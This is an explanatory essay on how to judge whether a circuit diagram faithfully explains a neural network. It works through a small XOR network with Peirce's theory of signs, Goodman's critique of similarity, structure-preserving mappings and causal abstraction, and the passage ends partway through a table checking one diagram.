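# Structural similarity as a test of whether a circuit diagram faithfully explains a neural network

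## What a circuit diagram of a neural network claims

A circuit diagram of a neural network is a drawing that explains how the network produces some behaviour. Its boxes stand for parts of the network, its arrows show which parts influence which others, and most boxes are labelled with what the part does. Such drawings are a standard product of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computations. An automatic training process sets the numbers inside a network, so there is no blueprint to check the drawing against. Researchers can inspect these numbers, but there may be billions of them, and reading them explains very little about how the network works.

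One test of whether a circuit diagram is right is structural similarity, an idea with roots in the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of diagrams. The relations among the parts of the diagram should match the relations among what those parts stand for. Before applying this test, we need to know what the diagram represents and how much a person claims by publishing it.

### A network small enough to work through

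Neural networks consist of simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). The result is the unit's activation. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

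The classic small example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single unit with a yes-or-no threshold cannot do it. Such a unit draws one straight line through the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line puts (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. One hidden layer with two units is enough. Call the following network N, with inputs x1 and x2 that are each 0 or 1:

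- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. That alone would give the right output in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, (1,1), h1 is too high by 2, and h2 switches on and subtracts 2.

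N comes from the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, which specifies the weights instead of learning them through training. The chapter notes that training would usually not produce such clean whole numbers, so N is easier to study than any real network. Jurafsky and Martin draw the output as a third ReLU unit, while the original leaves it linear, as above. Both versions give the same outputs on the four inputs, since y is never negative there. They can differ once an experimenter overwrites activations, because the linear version can then produce negative outputs.

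### Features, circuits and interventions

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and blocks of ordinary units, called MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Each head and each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the initial encoding and everything earlier components have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Single units in these models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to work with features, which are directions (or more complicated shapes) in the space of activations. A feature's strength varies with the presence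 of some concept, and changing that strength changes behaviour related to the concept.

A computational graph represents a network's computation as nodes and directed edges. The nodes are components or features, and the edges show where the output of one enters the computation of another. A circuit is a part of that graph said to produce a particular behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C also holds information about B. A later head, the induction head, can then match the second B to that information and raise the probability of C. The core of this circuit can be drawn as two nodes, one for each head, with an edge from the first to the second.

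Some circuits are meant to cover a whole task, represented by a set of inputs, and others only a single query. Attribution graphs cover a single query and come from a substitute for the original model, so *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats them as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention.

Most tests use one of two kinds of intervention. The simpler is ablation, in which the experimenter removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with a value from another input. The choice of replacement can change the result. For example, N should output 0 on the input (1,1). Replacing h2 with zero gives an output of 2, replacing it with its average over the four inputs (¼) gives 1.5, and replacing it with its value from (0,1) gives 2 again. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller,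 Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) surveys such choices in experiments on transformers and concludes that measures of faithfulness are not robust to them.

The other is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations.
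2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is", where it answers "Berlin".
3. Run the Germany sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value from the France run.

If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that component carries information the model uses to answer. We can do the same by hand in N. Running N on (0,0) and overwriting h1 with its value on (0,1) changes the output from 0 to 1.

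### Same outputs, same steps

An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network on a stated set of inputs. It is mechanistically faithful if its steps also match the network's intermediate steps.

Two systems can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) quotes an example from the philosopher of science Carl Craver, in which a slide rule, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, reproduces human multiplication, though hardly anyone multiplies that way. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) uses an example from computer science, where many different sorting algorithms turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered one.

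In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the stricter notion "explanatory faithfulness". An explanation is faithful in this sense, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it specifies at each layer closely match the model's. This definition applies only if the explanation's intermediate states can be compared with the network's. Numerical states can be compared directly, but a diagram whose boxes hold "true" or "false" can be compared only after someone has decided, for example, whether an activation of 2 counts as "true".

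Whether an explanation of N is behaviourally faithful depends on the set of inputs. If (1,1) is excluded, h2 is zero on every remaining input, so a diagram without h2 would be behaviourally faithful, and so would the explanation "OR". Both fail when (1,1) is included. Even an explanation that matches N on all four inputs can differ from it elsewhere. For example, the formula (x1 − x2)² matches N on all four, but at (½, ½), which is outside the intended inputs, the formula gives 0 and N gives 1. Olah similarly worries that a mechanism different from the network's own may generalise differently on inputs nobody has tried.

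A circuit can match a network's outputs without matching the steps that produce them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) treats agreement in outputs as necessary for agreement in the algorithm, but as only a "crude surrogate" for it. Agreement on a single input is even weaker evidence, since a circuit could compute a very different function that gives the same output for that input. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which a circuit drawn from a substitute model matches the behaviour of a small Boolean network but replaces the network's several steps with a sum of one-step routes.

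Much of the circuits literature uses "faithfulness" to mean behavioural faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score in a paper usually means that the circuit's outputs closely match the network's.

### Four claims in one drawing

Somebody who publishes a labelled circuit diagram has normally made four claims at once:

1. These parts matter to the behaviour.
2. They influence one another as the arrows show.
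3. Each part does what its label says.
4. Nothing left out matters.

They need different evidence, and it is easy to support one of them and come away believing all four.

The easiest claim in a circuit diagram to check is that a part matters. Experimenters can ablate the part and see whether the behaviour gets worse. They have done this with induction heads in small attention-only models, and Barez and colleagues count the result as causal support for the heads' role in learning from context.

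Ablating two components separately is not enough to justify an arrow between them. If ablating either of two heads damages the behaviour, the earlier head may act through the later one, or each may contribute to the output by its own route. The two ablations look the same either way. The usual standard for an arrow comes from the interventionist theory of causation. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else in the system stays fixed. To support an arrow, an experimenter therefore has to change what one component receives from another while holding the other routes fixed.

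Labels are the hardest of the four to back up. Those two experiments can show that a component has an effect and where the effect goes, but not what the component does. A common shortcut is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the component's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents the word. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, that labels based only on a network's structure may not reflect what its parts do.

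*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if ablating every edge outside it does not change the model's behaviour on the task. Real circuits seldom meet this standard, so the parts left out of the diagram usually matter at least a little. Barez and colleagues say that a typical circuit explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour, and that a single circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

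The scores used to test this claim are measured under abnormal conditions, because replacing everything outside the circuit changes the inputs to the parts inside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds cases where the standard score is higher for the one that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well. In the most striking case, the worse circuit also scores above a benchmark's reference circuit, whose mechanism was already known. A good score is still some evidence that nothing important is missing from the circuit, but it looks like weaker evidence than the field has tended to assume, and it has no direct bearing on the labels.

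### Picking out a subgraph and restating it as an algorithm

The four claims fall into two groups because a researcher who draws a circuit diagram interprets the network in two separate steps. The researcher first picks out a subgraph of the network, claiming that those components, connected in that way, produce the behaviour. The researcher then restates the subgraph as an algorithm that a person can follow, and adds labels only at this second step.

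Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "where" and the "what" of an explanation. The "where" is a subgraph of the network's computational graph that contains at least one path from an input to an output. The "what" is an algorithm, linked to the subgraph by an alignment map, a function that matches activations to values of the algorithm's variables. Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles: some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component acts as an AND gate that confirms there are four of them. The modules alone would be a circuit. They become an explanation, in their sense, when someone adds that a particular range of activations means "right angle here" and that the last step is AND.

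Researchers do the two jobs in either order. Some search for a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, then try to work out what its parts compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network's activations for where the algorithm's variables might be. Gauderis and colleagues describe the usual procedure as decomposition, then description, then validation. They point out that a bad decomposition is hard to recover from, because if it divides the network in the wrong places, even accurate descriptions of the pieces will not add up to an account of the whole.

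The first job is trivial for N. The network has two hidden units and XOR requires both, so the circuit is the whole network. Any remaining disagreement must be about the restatement.

### Two rival diagrams of N

Here are two candidates. Both send the inputs x1 and x2 to each of two middle boxes, and send the outputs of those boxes to a final box.

In diagram A, the middle boxes are labeled "OR" and "AND", and the final box is labeled "OR and not AND". The algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then outputs yes if at least one is on but not both.

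In diagram B, the middle boxes are labeled "first only" and "second only", and the final box is labeled "OR". The diagram's algorithm checks whether x1 is on without x2, checks whether x2 is on without x1, and outputs yes if either is true.

| x1, x2 | A: OR | A: AND | A: output | B: first only | B: second only | B: output | y in N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
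| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both are correct definitions of exclusive or. Both agree with N on all four inputs, so both score perfectly on behavioural faithfulness. Without their labels, the two drawings are identical, and either would serve as a wiring plan of N.

Yet A and B describe different computations. In A, one of the middle boxes can override the other and produce a no, while in B either middle box is enough to produce a yes. On the input (1,1), both middle boxes are on in A and off in B. Méloux and colleagues, working with slightly larger XOR networks, found that incompatible explanations can also do equally well on stricter criteria than matching outputs, a situation known as non-identifiability. Choosing between A and B requires looking at the middle boxes, and therefore saying what it takes for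 a labeled box to stand for something in N.

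## Peirce's account of how a diagram represents

A labelled box can stand for something in N only if something connects the two. The American logician and philosopher Charles Peirce (1839–1914) classified signs by what this connection is. His best-known statement of the classification is in the posthumous *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), and it has three classes:

- An icon stands for its object because of a character the icon has in itself. An artist's sketch for a statue has its shape whether or not anybody ever carves the statue.
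- An index stands for its object because of a real connection between them. A weathercock is an index of the wind's direction because the wind turns it.
- A symbol stands for its object because of a general rule or habit of interpretation. Most words are symbols.

Many signs belong to more than one class. Stjernfelt (2019) points out in *Dimensions of Peircean diagrammaticality* that a topographic map is mostly an icon of the landscape, but that its place names are indices that tie it to a particular landscape.

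In *On the Algebra of Logic* (1885), Peirce argues that a perfect logical notation would need icons, indices and symbols, which he calls "tokens" in that paper. Tokens make statements general. Indices specify what the statements are about, since no description can distinguish the actual world from an imaginary one. With tokens and indices alone we could express any proposition, but we could not reason about it. For Peirce, reasoning consists in observing that where certain relations hold, certain others hold too. To observe relations, we need an icon that displays them.

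### Images, diagrams and metaphors

Peirce also divides icons by how they resemble their objects. An image shares simple qualities, such as colour, with its object. A diagram represents the relations among the parts of its object by analogous relations among its own parts. A metaphor works through a parallel with something else, as when people call a king the father of his subjects.

A diagram in this sense need not look like its object. Peirce gives the example of a brace with the word "Signs" on one side and "Icons", "Indices" and "Symbols" on the other. The brace resembles its object only in correctly showing how the three classes relate to one another and to the general class. A box in a drawing of N likewise looks nothing like h1, a number that a computer gets by adding two inputs.

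Scholars disagree about how seriously to take this division of icons. Stjernfelt considers it a hasty attempt that Peirce never repeated. Images involve one-place qualities and diagrams mainly two-place relations, so one would expect metaphors to involve three-place relations, but Peirce defines them by a different criterion. A discarded draft has "examples" where the famous version has metaphors. Nöth (2024) defends the division and warns against reducing Peirce's icons to diagrams. Structural similarity depends only on the definition of a diagram, so the disagreement matters little here.

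Peirce's definition describes the relations as "mainly dyadic", meaning that they hold between two things, as an arrow does. But how h1 and h2 combine to determine y is a relation among three things. Diagrams A and B have the same two arrows running into the final box, but that box is labelled "OR and not AND" in A and "OR" in B, so the arrows do not show how their sources combine. Stjernfelt notes that diagrams can show three-place relations, and that Peirce defined a notation for one, but A and B use the label to show how h1 and h2 combine.

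### What we can learn by looking at a diagram

Peirce also claims that by observing an icon, we can discover truths about its object other than those we needed to construct it. For example, two photographs are enough to draw a map. In algebra, his main case, rearranging a formula may reveal properties that were not apparent before, which is why Peirce counts formulas as icons even though their signs are conventional.

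For example, N has six connections: x1 to h1, x1 to h2, x2 to h1, x2 to h2, h1 to y, and h2 to y. Suppose we draw them one at a time, looking only at the two units each one joins. The finished drawing shows four routes from the inputs to the output, although we specified only individual connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001) notes that the literature on diagrams calls conclusions we can read off a drawing in this way "free rides".

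Some deductions require us to alter the diagram before we observe it. Peirce calls these "theorematic", and those that need only observation "corollarial". If we erase both middle boxes from the drawing of N, no route from the inputs to y remains. So if an experimenter holds h1 and h2 fixed, changing the inputs should have no effect on y, as the equation y = h1 − 2·h2 confirms. The conclusion holds for N only because the drawing includes every connection. If N also had a direct connection from x1 to y that the drawing omitted, our reasoning about the drawing would still be valid, but the conclusion about N would be false.

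Stjernfelt treats this capacity for discovery as a working criterion of iconicity, which he calls the "non-trivial" definition of an icon. We judge a sign by what a user can find out by manipulating it, rather than by whether it resembles its object. By this standard, which he calls operational iconicity, Peirce's 1885 algebra is equivalent to his later existential graphs, which express logic with lines and enclosures, because logicians can prove the same theorems in both.

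Peirce still thought the graphs were more iconic, so Stjernfelt adds another standard, optimal iconicity, which concerns how directly a sign's visible relations show the relations it represents. The algebraic formula for "everybody loves somebody" uses each variable twice, while the graph has a single line for each. Similarly, a written list of N's six connections names h1 three times, while the drawing has one box for it. The list and the drawing support the same conclusions about routes, but the routes are easier to see in the drawing.

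Both standards compare ways of writing information down, so we can't use either to check whether a circuit diagram is correct. A clear diagram is equally easy to reason with whether or not it shows the right wiring.

### Mistaking the diagram for the network

Peirce also writes that in the middle of our reasoning we largely forget how abstract the diagram is, and "the diagram is for us the very thing". He compares this to the moment in front of a painting when we lose the awareness that it is only a painting. Stjernfelt reads the passage as describing a phase of reasoning in which we set the abstractness aside and work on the diagram as if it were the object.

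Peirce defends such experiments on diagrams in a draft of *Prolegomena to an Apology for Pragmaticism* (1906), through an imaginary argument with a general. The general objects that a chemist experiments on the very substance being investigated, while a diagram has no real connection with the things it represents. Peirce replies that the chemist is investigating the molecular structure that every sample of the substance shares, not the particular sample, which the chemist may throw away afterwards. Likewise, someone who experiments on a diagram is investigating the form of a relation, and the diagram has that very form.

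Peirce's example is the lens equation, 1/F1 + 1/F2 = 1/F0, where F1 and F2 are the distances of the two foci from the lens and F0 is its principal focal distance. The rules of algebra relate the three letters to one another, whatever the letters mean, and this relation has the same form as the one among the three distances.

The reply works for the lens because we already have good reason to think the equation is true of lenses. With a circuit diagram, we are still trying to find out whether the diagram and the network share a form. We can't settle that by experimenting on the diagram, because those experiments only show what follows if the diagram is right.

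Diagram B shows the danger. On the input (1,1), both of its middle boxes are off and its output is 0. Someone who treats B as if it were the network would conclude that removing either box makes no difference on this input, because both are already off. But in N, h2 is 1 on this input, and replacing it with zero changes the output from 0 to 2. The conclusion is correct for B, and the mistake is to assume that it also holds for N. This mistake is easy to miss because B gives the right output on all four inputs.

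### The three kinds of sign in a circuit diagram

*How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2020) and *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) already apply Peirce to drawings of neural networks, and both use his phrase "icons of relation". Both are about architecture diagrams, in which the designers of a system show how they put it together. A circuit diagram instead shows what somebody believes they have found inside a trained network, so applying Peirce's classification to it is a reconstruction.

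On this reconstruction, the arrows work as an icon because their pattern on the page is supposed to have the same form as the pattern of influence in the network. Convention also plays a part, since nothing about an arrow's shape makes it mean influence. Peirce allows for this, and singles out icons "in which the likeness is aided by conventional rules" as especially worth attention.

The labels are symbols. The word "AND" has nothing in common with h2, and a reader has to know the word to understand the box. In another draft, transcribed on FromThePage, Peirce writes that no operation on a symbol can give us more than a different form of thought about its object. If we replace "AND" with "both inputs are on", for example, we reword the claim about h2 but learn nothing new about it.

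The diagram also needs an index to tie it to one particular network. In an 1896 review, which Ransdell (2005) reprints in *Role of Icons in Predication*, Peirce writes that an icon "does not relate to any particular thing". A drawing of the induction circuit as two nodes with an arrow between them fits every model that contains such a pair of attention heads, and it would fit an imaginary model equally well. It becomes a refutable claim only when a caption names the model and identifies the heads.

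The text in a box can therefore both name a part and describe it. In a box that reads "h2: AND", "h2" picks out a unit without describing it, while "AND" describes the unit and may be false of it. In 1885 Peirce classed the letters on a geometrical diagram as nearly pure indices because they also pick things out without describing them. He later decided that such letters are not strictly indices, since an index has to be an individual thing. So only the descriptions of what a part does are symbols in the full sense, while the names that identify the part are closer to indices.

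An arrow can also be partly an index, depending on where it comes from. Peirce classes photographs as indices, even though they resemble what they show, because the camera physically forces them to correspond to it. An arrow that a program draws whenever a measured effect exceeds some threshold is a little like a photograph. An arrow that a researcher draws on a hunch may look the same on the page, but it is more like another of Peirce's examples, in which he guesses that zebras are obstinate because they look like donkeys.

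### Why structure cannot check labels

Drawings of neural networks convey much of their meaning through labels. Marshall and colleagues report that all the architecture diagrams they surveyed used arrows and almost all had English labels. They take this to suggest that the shapes themselves mean rather little. A and B are an extreme case because they differ only in their labels.

Structural similarity compares the relations in a diagram with those in the network. To test a drawing of N, we check whether each of its six arrows matches a connection between the corresponding units. We don't need to read the labels. All six arrows are still correct if we swap "OR" and "AND" in the middle boxes of diagram A, use B's labels instead, or label the middle boxes with unrelated words.

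We can also hold the diagram fixed and change the network. Suppose we raise only the bias of h2, from −1 to 0, so that h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2).

| x1, x2 | h2 in N | y in N | h2 after the change | y after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The altered network no longer computes exclusive or. Its h2 is active whenever at least one input is on, so "AND" no longer describes it. But the network still has the same six connections, and diagram A matches them as well as before.

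The label "AND" describes a relation, namely how the state of the box depends on the states of the two inputs, so a richer comparison can partly check it. If the diagram's conventions give every box a state, on or off, we can compare those states with the activations in N, and h2 does behave as "AND" requires, since it is active only on (1,1). But this comparison uses information that the arrows do not contain, and it needs a further rule about which activations count as "on". It also seems unlikely to settle whether a label such as "France" is right, because that label describes a feature by something outside the network, and the comparison covers only relations among the network's own parts.

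### Goodman's objections to similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that similarity could explain representation. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he pointed out that similarity is symmetric and representation is not. A duke resembles his portrait as much as the portrait resembles him, but the duke does not represent the portrait. In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) he argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar tells us almost nothing until we say in which respect.

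Both objections apply to drawings of N. If a drawing has the same pattern of connections as N, then N has the same pattern as the drawing. An office where two clerks each report to the same two managers, and both managers report to one director, also has this pattern, but nobody would call the office a diagram of N.

In the *Collected Papers*, Peirce allows that any object can be an icon of any other that it resembles, provided that somebody uses it as a sign. This use determines which object represents the other. A mismatch between a drawing and a network is a fault in the network if an engineer built the network from the drawing, but a fault in the drawing if a researcher drew it from an existing network.

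Peirce also holds that a sign stands for its object only in some respect, which he sometimes calls the sign's ground. A diagram needs a convention to fix that respect. In a manuscript of about 1906 that Stjernfelt quotes, Peirce says that every diagram needs "general understandings or explicit rules" about which other diagrams could replace it. Under such rules, for instance, we may redraw a line thicker without changing what the diagram means.

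Whether a drawing is correct can depend on the convention for reading it. Suppose a drawing of N has the box for h1 above the box for h2. If height stands for activation on the input (1,1), the drawing is correct, because h1 is 2 there and h2 is 1. If height stands for the size of a unit's weight in the formula for y, the drawing is wrong, because that weight is 1 for h1 and 2 for h2. Under the usual convention, height means nothing, so the vertical order of the boxes doesn't affect whether the drawing is correct.

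Architecture diagrams often leave such things unspecified. Marshall and colleagues interviewed twelve practitioners and found that one source of confusion was whether a precise depiction was meaningful. They also quote Justin Zobel's complaint, in his guide to writing in computer science, that lines in system diagrams often stand for both control flow and data flow.

The convention for reading a diagram has to be fixed before the researcher sees the network, because a researcher who can choose it afterward can make almost any drawing count as correct. For N, we can stipulate that boxes stand for units, that an arrow means that one unit's activation enters the next unit's sum with a non-zero weight, and that nothing else about the layout means anything. Each of the six arrows is then either correct or incorrect. In replying this way, we concede to Goodman that use and convention, rather than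 similarity, explain why the drawing represents N. Similarity only has to explain what makes the drawing accurate, which is enough for a test of circuit diagrams.

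## The test: a mapping that preserves relations

Once we have defined what boxes and arrows mean, we can check each arrow in a drawing of N separately. To check the whole drawing, we need a mapping between the drawing and N, which is a rule that assigns parts of one to parts of the other. Several kinds of mapping preserve relations, and they differ in how much they let a diagram simplify N.

### Isomorphisms, homomorphisms and partial mappings

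In mathematics and logic, a structure is a set of objects together with relations among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) explains that the only thing that matters about the objects is how many there are, and that a relation is just a list of the objects it holds between. In this sense, the wiring of N is a structure with five objects (x1, x2, h1, h2 and y) and one relation, "feeds into", which is a list of six pairs.

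Three kinds of mapping matter for circuit diagrams:

- An isomorphism pairs off the objects of two structures one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds between objects exactly when the matching relation holds between their partners. A drawing with five boxes and the right six arrows is isomorphic to the wiring of N.
- A homomorphism carries every relation in the first structure over to the second, but several objects may share a partner. For example, we can send x1 and x2 to a box "inputs", h1 and h2 to a box "hidden layer", and y to a box "output". With one arrow from the first box to the second and another from the second to the third, every connection in N has an arrow.
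- A partial mapping leaves some objects without a partner. If we draw only x1, x2 and h2, with two arrows, the mapping from N to the drawing assigns nothing to h1 or y.

A homomorphism from N to the drawing can exist even if the drawing has false arrows. Suppose we add an arrow to the three-box drawing that runs straight from "inputs" to "output". The mapping is still a homomorphism, because every connection in N still has an arrow. But the new arrow is false, since N has no direct connection from an input to y. To rule out false arrows, we also have to check that every arrow in the drawing matches at least one connection in N.

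Even an isomorphism may not determine which box stands for which unit. There are four isomorphisms between N and its five-box drawing, because we can swap the boxes matched to x1 and x2, those matched to h1 and h2, both pairs, or neither. Fewer mappings pass when we ask them to preserve more relations. If we replace "feeds into" with two relations, "raises" and "lowers", only two isomorphisms remain. We can no longer swap the boxes matched to h1 and h2, because h1 raises y and h2 lowers it.

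Some philosophers also allow partial relations, which may leave it undefined whether certain objects are related. These would suit a partly investigated circuit. A researcher who has tested only four of N's six connections could record the other two as undetermined, whereas readers of an ordinary drawing may take a missing arrow to mean that there is no connection.

### Why several network states should share one diagram state

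The mappings so far match parts with parts, so they don't distinguish diagram A from diagram B. To tell the diagrams apart, we have to match states with states. A state of N is a list of five numbers, one for each unit, and a state of diagram A is a list of five truth values, one for each box.

An isomorphism between states would need a separate diagram state for every network state. On the four inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so the box "OR" would need three values, perhaps "none", "one" and "both". A large model's activations can take an enormous number of values, so its diagram would be a second copy of the model and no easier to understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions satires by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which cartographers make a map as large as the country, and people abandon the map. A useful diagram needs a many-to-one mapping, in which both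 1 and 2 count as "OR is true".

Merging values can also improve a causal explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a crimson target. Saying that the crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored a scarlet target.

But we can only merge values whose effects are the same at the level of detail we have chosen. When h2 is 0, setting h1 to 1 makes y equal to 1, and setting h1 to 2 makes y equal to 2. We can merge these two values of h1 only because we also merge the values of y, counting everything above 0.5 as "true". So which values we can merge in one box depends on the mappings for the boxes it feeds.

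### Reasoning about a system through a stand-in

The philosopher Chris Swoyer called it "surrogative reasoning" when we reason about one thing by working on a representation of it. On his account, a representation can support this reasoning when it shares structure with what it represents. We translate a question about the original into a question about the representation, answer that question, and translate the answer back.

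For example, we might ask what N would do on the input (1,1) if we switched off h2. In diagram A, "OR" is then on and "AND" is off, so the final box gives "yes", which translates back to y being above 0.5. In N, y would be 2, so the answer is right.

The relations a mapping preserves, and the direction in which it preserves them, determine which answers we can translate back. Swoyer defined a family of mappings, called Δ/Ψ-morphisms, that specify whether each relation carries over from the system to the stand-in, from the stand-in to the system, or both ways.

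Contessa argues in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning* that a thing represents a system for a user when the user interprets the thing in terms of that system. The interpretation lets the user make valid inferences about the system, but these need not be sound, meaning that their conclusions can be false. Diagram B, for example, represents N but led us to a false conclusion about removing h2. We therefore need the test to show when the conclusions will be true.

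### Kaplan and Craver's requirement

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they model the brain. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model explains a phenomenon, as opposed to redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism behind the phenomenon. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, quote the requirement in full. It has two clauses:

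1. The variables in the model correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism.
2. The dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the mechanism's components.

The formula (x1 − x2)² gives the same outputs as N on all four inputs but fails the first clause. Its intermediate step, the difference x1 − x2, is −1 on (0,1) and 1 on (1,0). N's hidden units have the same activations on both inputs, so nothing in the hidden layer corresponds to the difference. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the formula only redescribes what N does.

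In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza argues that we can describe a mechanism by its functional organisation and leave out the physical details. On this view, a neural network can have the components that the first clause requires. Rabiza notes that computers usually simulate these networks through matrix operations, so a unit such as h2 isn't a separate physical object, and a strict mechanist could therefore deny that N is a mechanism. But a functional description seems good enough for circuit diagrams, since experimenters test them by overwriting activations and don't need to know which transistors store them.

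Cao and Yamins add that a model should be "runnable", meaning it contains enough of the causal structure to reproduce the phenomenon. The bare wiring of N is not runnable, because we can't compute an output from arrows alone. Diagram A becomes runnable when we add its labels. Rabiza describes a much larger example, in which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out how the image-recognition network InceptionV1 detects curves, then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow their account. The handmade curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is good evidence that the account includes enough to detect curves, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 detects them in the same way.

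Kaplan and Craver's second clause requires causal relations, and the usual way to check for those is to intervene.

### Intervening, then translating

Geiger and colleagues use a theory called causal abstraction to state when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. They treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models. Each model has variables, possible values for each variable, and a mechanism that computes each variable's value from the others. N's mechanisms are its equations, and diagram A's are the operations in its boxes. A basic intervention replaces one or more mechanisms with fixed values, as when an experimenter sets h2 to 0.

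The test needs two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the diagram. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the diagram. The diagram passes if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the diagram after ω(i).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the diagram, and run the diagram. Mathematicians say the two routes "commute" if they always give the same result.

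The alignment map determines both translations. It assigns each diagram variable its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function from the group's values to the diagram variable's values. The diagram leaves out any remaining network variables. Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values. For N and diagram A, we only need to merge values.

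Their own worked example uses all three. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks each pair for equality, then checks whether the two results agree. They chose a network's weights by hand to implement this algorithm, and aligned each equality check with four units in the first hidden layer. Three possible shapes give 81 inputs. There are 81² (6,561) interventions when one source input supplies the values and 81³ (531,441) when two do. They report that they checked all of these in code and that the network matched the algorithm every time.

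In a trained network, individual units may not correspond to the boxes in the diagram. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network in which two units hold x1 and x2 as coordinates on axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit alone stands for x1 or x2, but rotating the axes back recovers both. The parts that correspond to boxes can be directions in the space of activations. Researchers can train a program to search for the right rotation, a method called distributed alignment search.

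### Diagram A passes

To test diagram A on N, we use the following alignment:

- An input of 1 means "true", and an input of 0 means "false".
- "OR" is true when h1 is above 0.
- "AND" is true when h2 is above 0.
- The output is true when y is above 0.5.

We begin with the middle boxes. Across the four input combinations, h1 is above 0 exactly when at least one input is on, and h2 is above 0 only when both are. The boxes therefore depend on the inputs as their labels require.

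For the final box, we need every combination of values that h1 and h2 can take. Across the four inputs, h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and h2 takes the values 0 and 1, so there are six combinations.

| h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 | y translated | OR | AND | Output of A | Occurs without intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | false | false | false | false | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | true | true | false | true | yes |
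| 2 | 0 | 2 | true | true | false | true | no |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | false | false | true | false | no |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | false | true | true | false | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | false | true | true | false | yes |

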